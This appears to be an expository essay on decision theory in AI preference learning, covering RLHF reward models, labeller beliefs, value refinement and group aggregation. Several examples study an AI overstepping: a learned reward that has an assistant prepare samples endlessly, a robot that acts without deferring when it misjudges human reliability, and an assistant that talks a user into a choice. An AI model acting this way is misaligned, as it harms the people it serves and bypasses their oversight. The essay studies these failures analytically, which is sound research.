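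A more troublesome family of rewards adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving. Suppose the park route takes 20 minutes and the main road 25, and the commuter cares only about time, so the routes total −20 and −25. Ignoring discounting, her choices fit equally well with a second reward that also adds 10 for turning towards the park and subtracts 10 for driving out of it. Then roadworks send everyone who makes that turn onto a ring road that avoids the park and takes 30 minutes. Because she cares only about time, she will now take the main road. But under the second reward, the turn still adds 10 and nothing is subtracted later, so the ring road totals −20 and a system using that reward would wrongly predict that she will keep turning.

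A learner can determine someone's reward up to a constant by observing them in two sufficiently different environments. It can also assume it knows the reward of one action in every state, but if that assumption is wrong, the model will fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what happens after a change. Economists sometimes fix the reward and infer the beliefs instead. One study assumed professional tennis players want to win the game and used their serves to infer how likely they thought a serve in each direction was to succeed.

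All these methods assume that people pursue their rewards reasonably well. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked what a learner could infer without that assumption. They split behaviour into a reward and a "planner", which is a rule that turns rewards into actions. Take a woman who chooses tea over coffee every morning:

| How she chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|
| She picks what she wants most | Tea |
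| She picks what she wants least | Coffee |
| She picks tea whatever she wants | Anything |

Every row fits, and watching more mornings wouldn't change that. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, since some absurd combinations of planner and reward are about as simple as any that fit. The true account of a person, including her biases, is likely to be more complicated. A learner therefore has to start with assumptions about how people choose and what kinds of mistakes they make.

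### Choices that rest on false beliefs

Developers of language models infer human preferences mainly from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two outputs, or between two clips of a robot's behaviour, and the system fits a reward function that predicts their choices. The standard model adds up the rewards within each clip and gives the clip with the higher total a higher probability of being chosen.

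Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that this ignores what people expect to happen after the clip ends. They describe a robot on a grid that has to reach a treasure. Suppose reaching the treasure adds 10 to the score and each step subtracts 1. Clip A shows the robot taking one step left, to the edge of the grid, and clip B shows it taking two steps right, which leaves it three steps from the treasure. The standard model scores A at −1 and B at −2, so it predicts that people will prefer A. But someone who knows that the left edge is a dead end will also count the treasure and the steps still needed to reach it, which are six after A and three after B. That person will score A at −1 + 4 = 3 and B at −2 + 7 = 5, and so prefer B.

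Suppose she wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. She thinks the treasure is only two steps from the left edge, so she scores A at −1 + 8 = 7 and chooses it. An existing alternative to the standard model scores each step by how close it comes to the best possible action. That model accounts for expectations but assumes they are correct, so a learner that used it and knew the real map would conclude from her choice that she wanted something at the left edge.

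Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip as

Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T),

where V(s_T) is the person's own estimate, right or wrong, of what is still to come from the clip's final state. They prove that if a learner finds functions r and V that match all of her preferences between clips, then r correctly represents what she wants in the long run, even if V rests on false beliefs. The two can be told apart because a square's reward counts in every clip that passes through it, whereas the estimate counts only in clips that end there.

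The theorem assumes that she judges every clip by one consistent set of beliefs about how events will continue, and that she thinks the effects of where a clip ends will eventually fade. It also uses comparisons between clips that start in different places. If both clips in every pair started from the same square, a learner could add the commuter's kind of bonus for entering and leaving squares, adjust V to match, and fit the data equally well. The same problem arises for chatbots, because people normally compare two answers to the same prompt.

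If people choose in this forward-looking way, a learner that uses the standard model can mistake means for ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that when people compare single steps, the learned reward equals V plus a constant. We can illustrate their three-state example with a biologist. She waits an average of 28 days for time on a microscope, spends an unpleasant day preparing samples (−1), gets a result worth 20 the next day, and starts waiting again. The cycle takes 30 days on average and earns 19/30 ≈ 0.63 a day.

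Since she always chooses preparing over waiting, a learner might give preparation a reward of 1. An assistant that prepares samples forever would then earn 1 a day, while one that completes the cycle would earn only 21/30 = 0.7. The assistant would therefore prepare samples forever, at a real value of −1 a day, the worst possible result. In Jeffrey's terms, "I prepare samples" is desirable because of what she expects to follow. The learner has treated that desirability as the utility of a Savage consequence, which stays the same even when no result follows.

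People also have beliefs about the AI system itself. Suppose a cliff road saves time worth 10, but a crash costs 200. The road is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.9 to someone who thinks a self-driving car has a 1% chance of crashing there, and −11 to someone who thinks the chance is 10%. A learner that ignores this difference in beliefs will wrongly infer that the person who distrusts the car is timid.

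*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such beliefs change people's answers. They showed participants a video of a simulated car driving either well or badly, then asked them to compare faster clips with more cautious ones. Those who had seen bad driving favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (46 people in each group). The effect was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015), although neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that participants were extremely confident about.

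In simulations, a reliable agent scored 7.92 after learning from labellers who knew it was reliable, but 3.47 after learning from labellers who thought it moved at random half the time. An agent that did move at random half the time scored −7.36 with labellers who knew this, and −8.45 with labellers who thought it reliable. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people representative examples of what the system currently does before asking for their preferences.

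A learner that knows what a person believes can search for values that would explain her feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies when this search determines how good the AI system's behaviour really is by her values. The search can fail even when the learner knows her beliefs exactly, because several sets of values may explain her feedback but imply different ratings for the parts of the behaviour she didn't see.

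### Prompts as states

A language model has the same form as one of Savage's acts, with prompts as the states and responses (or probabilities of responses) as the consequences. A developer who chooses between two models doesn't know which prompts the model will receive, so she is choosing between acts.

A developer who compares answers to a single prompt learns which consequence is better in one state, but not how much that state matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method that relies only on such comparisons can always find the model the developer would most prefer. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another does slightly better on two other prompts, by 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far better overall.

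Savage's postulates would require each response to have the same utility whatever the prompt, which is false for a response like "Yes, that's safe". So the developer's utility is state-dependent. For the bettor in the rain, this prevented an observer from separating her probabilities from her utilities. The developer doesn't need to separate them, because only their product affects which model is best. If one prompt in a thousand is a medical question where a correction is worth $100, the correction is worth $0.10 per prompt on average, less than a $0.20 improvement on every prompt. But she does need to know the product, and comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't reveal it.

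RLHF usually gets around this with the Bradley–Terry model, which infers how much better one response is from how often people choose it:

P(people choose y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))).

Whitfill and Slocum reply that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The model treats the two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so there is no frequency to measure.

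They propose asking people how much they would pay for the better of two responses. They collected these willingness-to-pay judgments on more than 25,000 pairs, and the labellers said this took 6–10% longer than just choosing a response. A model trained on the judgments predicted held-out ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain comparisons. Some of that gain is expected, since the model trained on the same kind of answer it had to predict. The results on separate benchmarks are better evidence. Models fine-tuned on the judgments also did better there, including on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

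The method assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person whatever she is paying for, and it relies on payments that nobody actually made. It also measures what people think an improvement is worth, so someone who doesn't know that a piece of medical advice is dangerous won't offer much to correct it.

### Values that people haven't worked out yet

The methods so far assume that each person has settled values for the learner to discover. *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, by London and Mohseni (2025), treats values as something people can refine, and proves that people should usually expect to gain by refining their values before they act.

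London and Mohseni use the Jeffrey–Bolker framework because it treats acts as propositions, which we can divide into more specific ones. Suppose a woman deciding whether to take a year off work gives "I take a year off" a desirability of 50 and "I keep working" 45, but hasn't thought about what she would do with the year. She could split the first act into "I take a year off and travel" and "I take a year off and study". Refinement divides an act A into A-and-B₁ and A-and-B₂, where B₁ and B₂ are propositions the agent hasn't considered before. An atomless algebra always contains such propositions.

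She doesn't know how she will value the two parts until she thinks about them. London and Mohseni require only that she doesn't expect to change her mind in a predictable direction. If u₁ and u₂ are the values she will give the parts, and q is the probability she will then give B₁ supposing that A is true, their reflection principle says

Des(A) = E[q · u₁ + (1 − q) · u₂].

Suppose she thinks reflection is equally likely to have either of these results, and q is 1/2 in both:

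| After reflection | Travelling | Studying | A year off | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She finds that adventure matters more | 80 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| She finds that learning matters more | 30 | 70 | 50 | 70 |

The year off is worth 50 either way, as the principle requires. But after reflecting, she can choose the better part, which is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 70 = 75 on average, so reflection is worth 25 to her.

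The theorem generalizes this example. If an agent refines her best act into two parts, satisfies the reflection principle, gives both parts a positive probability, and thinks they might differ in value, then the expected value of her best option strictly increases. The proof uses little more than the fact that the larger of two different numbers exceeds any average that gives weight to both.

This theorem assumes that she loses nothing by reflecting. If successive rounds of reflection would gain her 25, 10 and 3, and each would lose her 5, London and Mohseni's rule for a fixed loss per round is to stop after two. The theorem also assumes that she can choose either part. If her employer decided whether she travelled or studied, she would still learn something about her values by splitting the proposition, but she couldn't pick the better part.

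The number q is her probability for one of her own acts. Savage's framework doesn't provide such probabilities, and Levi and Spohn would not allow her to use them while deciding. London and Mohseni suspect that similar results hold in Savage's framework, but nobody has yet worked them out.

An assistant that treated the woman's present answers as final would arrange a year off, because 50 is more than 45. If it then chose travel or study at random, she could expect 50. If it asked what she wanted from the year, it could give her 75, minus whatever value is lost by asking. So a learner should be willing to ask, and it needs a representation to which it can add distinctions that nobody made when it was trained.

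The same reasoning doesn't justify the assistant in supplying the answer. If the woman expects it to talk her into a year off, regardless of what she would otherwise have thought, she can predict that she will value the year off more after the conversation, and the reflection principle fails. London and Mohseni's theorem then no longer shows that the conversation is worth having.

### People who cannot choose

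Some annotators' answers may not express any preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often make up an answer on the spot, especially on questions of value. In two RLHF datasets, the inconsistencies were systematic, so averaging wouldn't remove them. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment about harm on 18.6% of prompts.

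*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that forcing people to choose can also make an AI system less likely to defer to them. In the paper's game, a robot can carry out a plan, do nothing, or let a human decide whether the plan goes ahead. The robot's goal is to achieve whatever the human wants, which it has to learn from her preferences.

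Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 0.6 chance of being worth 10 to her and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If she always judges correctly, she will allow the plan only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which is less than 2 when e exceeds 0.4.

Suppose that during training the robot made her choose between options she can't rank, such as a kinder response and a more honest one, and she picked one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone in this position will look irrational to the robot. If it concluded from her reversals that she decides at random, it would set e at 0.5, value deferring at 1, and go ahead without her. Yet she might be perfectly reliable about whether this plan is good.

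They conclude that the learner must be able to represent incomplete preferences. A robot that could record "she can't rank these" would have no reason to doubt her other answers. Annotators might overuse such an option to save effort, but an interviewer can check for this by improving one response slightly and asking again, as with the donor's free books.

London and Mohseni add that refinement sometimes removes the difficulty. If a doctor can't decide between honesty and compassion, splitting "I tell the patient the truth" into blunter and gentler ways of telling it may reveal an option that is both more honest and more compassionate than the others. She can then choose it without deciding how much weight to give each value.

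Benavoli and colleagues describe the human's options as Savage's acts but don't assume state-independent utility. Their robot learns a value for each whole act without separating the person's beliefs from her tastes. This keeps the robot from mistaking the effects of her beliefs for tastes, but it will also copy her factual errors. Benavoli and colleagues would also drop continuity, so that an instruction to shut down could take priority over any amount of success at a task.

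### Learning from many people

Developers usually pool the answers of many annotators. Whitfill and Slocum, for instance, divide each annotator's payments by the standard deviation of those payments so that richer people don't count for more. This treats everyone as caring equally about the improvements overall, which we can't infer from payments alone.

Some disagreements disappear when the parties distinguish more options. London and Mohseni imagine an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Cutting the orange in half gives each of them half of what they want, but separating the seeds from the rind gives both everything they want.

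Disagreements about facts are harder to deal with. Ann thinks there is an 80% chance of rain, and Ben thinks 20%. A plan would transfer one unit of utility from Ben to Ann if it rains, and from Ann to Ben if it stays dry. Each expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so both prefer the plan to doing nothing. But their gains and losses add up to zero in either case, so an assistant that maximized the expected sum of their utilities would be indifferent, whatever probability it assigned to rain. Giving Ann's utility double weight wouldn't help, because halving her stakes would create the same conflict.

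Broome explains the general result for a group that prefers whatever all its members prefer. If the group's preferences and each member's satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, then in theories like Savage's, the group and all its members must assign the same probability to every event. The group's utility must also be a sum of the members' utilities, as the economist John Harsanyi first proved in 1955 for known probabilities. Since people rarely agree on all probabilities, a group usually can't have coherent preferences that also respect unanimity.

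One solution is to respect unanimity about outcomes but not about plans. The assistant would take its values from Ann and Ben and its weather forecast from a better source. This is attractive because Ann and Ben can't both have the right odds. Broome, who had argued for this approach, raises the strong objection that even preferences about outcomes depend on beliefs, as with the swimmer who might get cramp. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, such preferences always depend on beliefs, so this solution isn't available there. A learner would face the same obstacle in practice, because it would first have to separate people's values from their beliefs.

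Broome expected Harsanyi's theorem to be easier to prove in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, because each ranking fits many utility functions and some of them might add up to the group's. In fact, it is harder. A simplified version of one of his counterexamples has four possible results of a local project:

| Result | Ann and Ben's probability | Ann's desirability | Ben's desirability | Group's probability | Group's desirability |
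|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lose | 1/4 | −1 | −1 | 1/4 | −1 |
| Only Ben gains | 1/4 | −1 | 1 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Both gain | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Only Ann gains | 1/4 | 1 | −1 | 3/8 | 0 |

Ann and Ben agree about every probability, but the group assigns "only Ann gains" three times the probability of "only Ben gains". The group's preferences still respect unanimity, because a proposition worth x to Ann and y to Ben is worth 2(x + y) / (4 + x − y) to the group, which rises whenever x or y does.

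No fixed weights on Ann's and Ben's utilities reproduce the group's ranking. "Both lose or only Ben gains" is worth −1 to Ann, 0 to Ben and −0.67 to the group. "Both lose or only Ann gains" is worth 0 to Ann, −1 to Ben and −0.4 to the group, so Ann's loss counts for more. But a gain of 1 is worth 0.4 to the group if it goes to Ann alone and 0.67 if it goes to Ben alone, so Ben's gain counts for more. Broome shows that fixed weights still fail with any other probabilities and desirabilities that fit the same rankings.

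In Savage's framework, we could expose the group's odd beliefs by offering it gambles. Jeffrey's framework has no arbitrary gambles, so the group has more freedom. To force agreement, Broome adds two assumptions. The first is that everyone's desirabilities are unbounded in both directions, which makes their probabilities unique. The second is that for anything one person cares about, something else is exactly as good or bad for her and leaves everyone else indifferent.

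He finds the second assumption implausible. Nearly everyone ranks nuclear war close to the bottom, so the assumption requires that for each person there is some private disaster that is just as bad for her and that nobody else minds. He also suggests that Harsanyi's conclusion may follow in other theories only because they require groups to have coherent preferences about gambles that could never take place.
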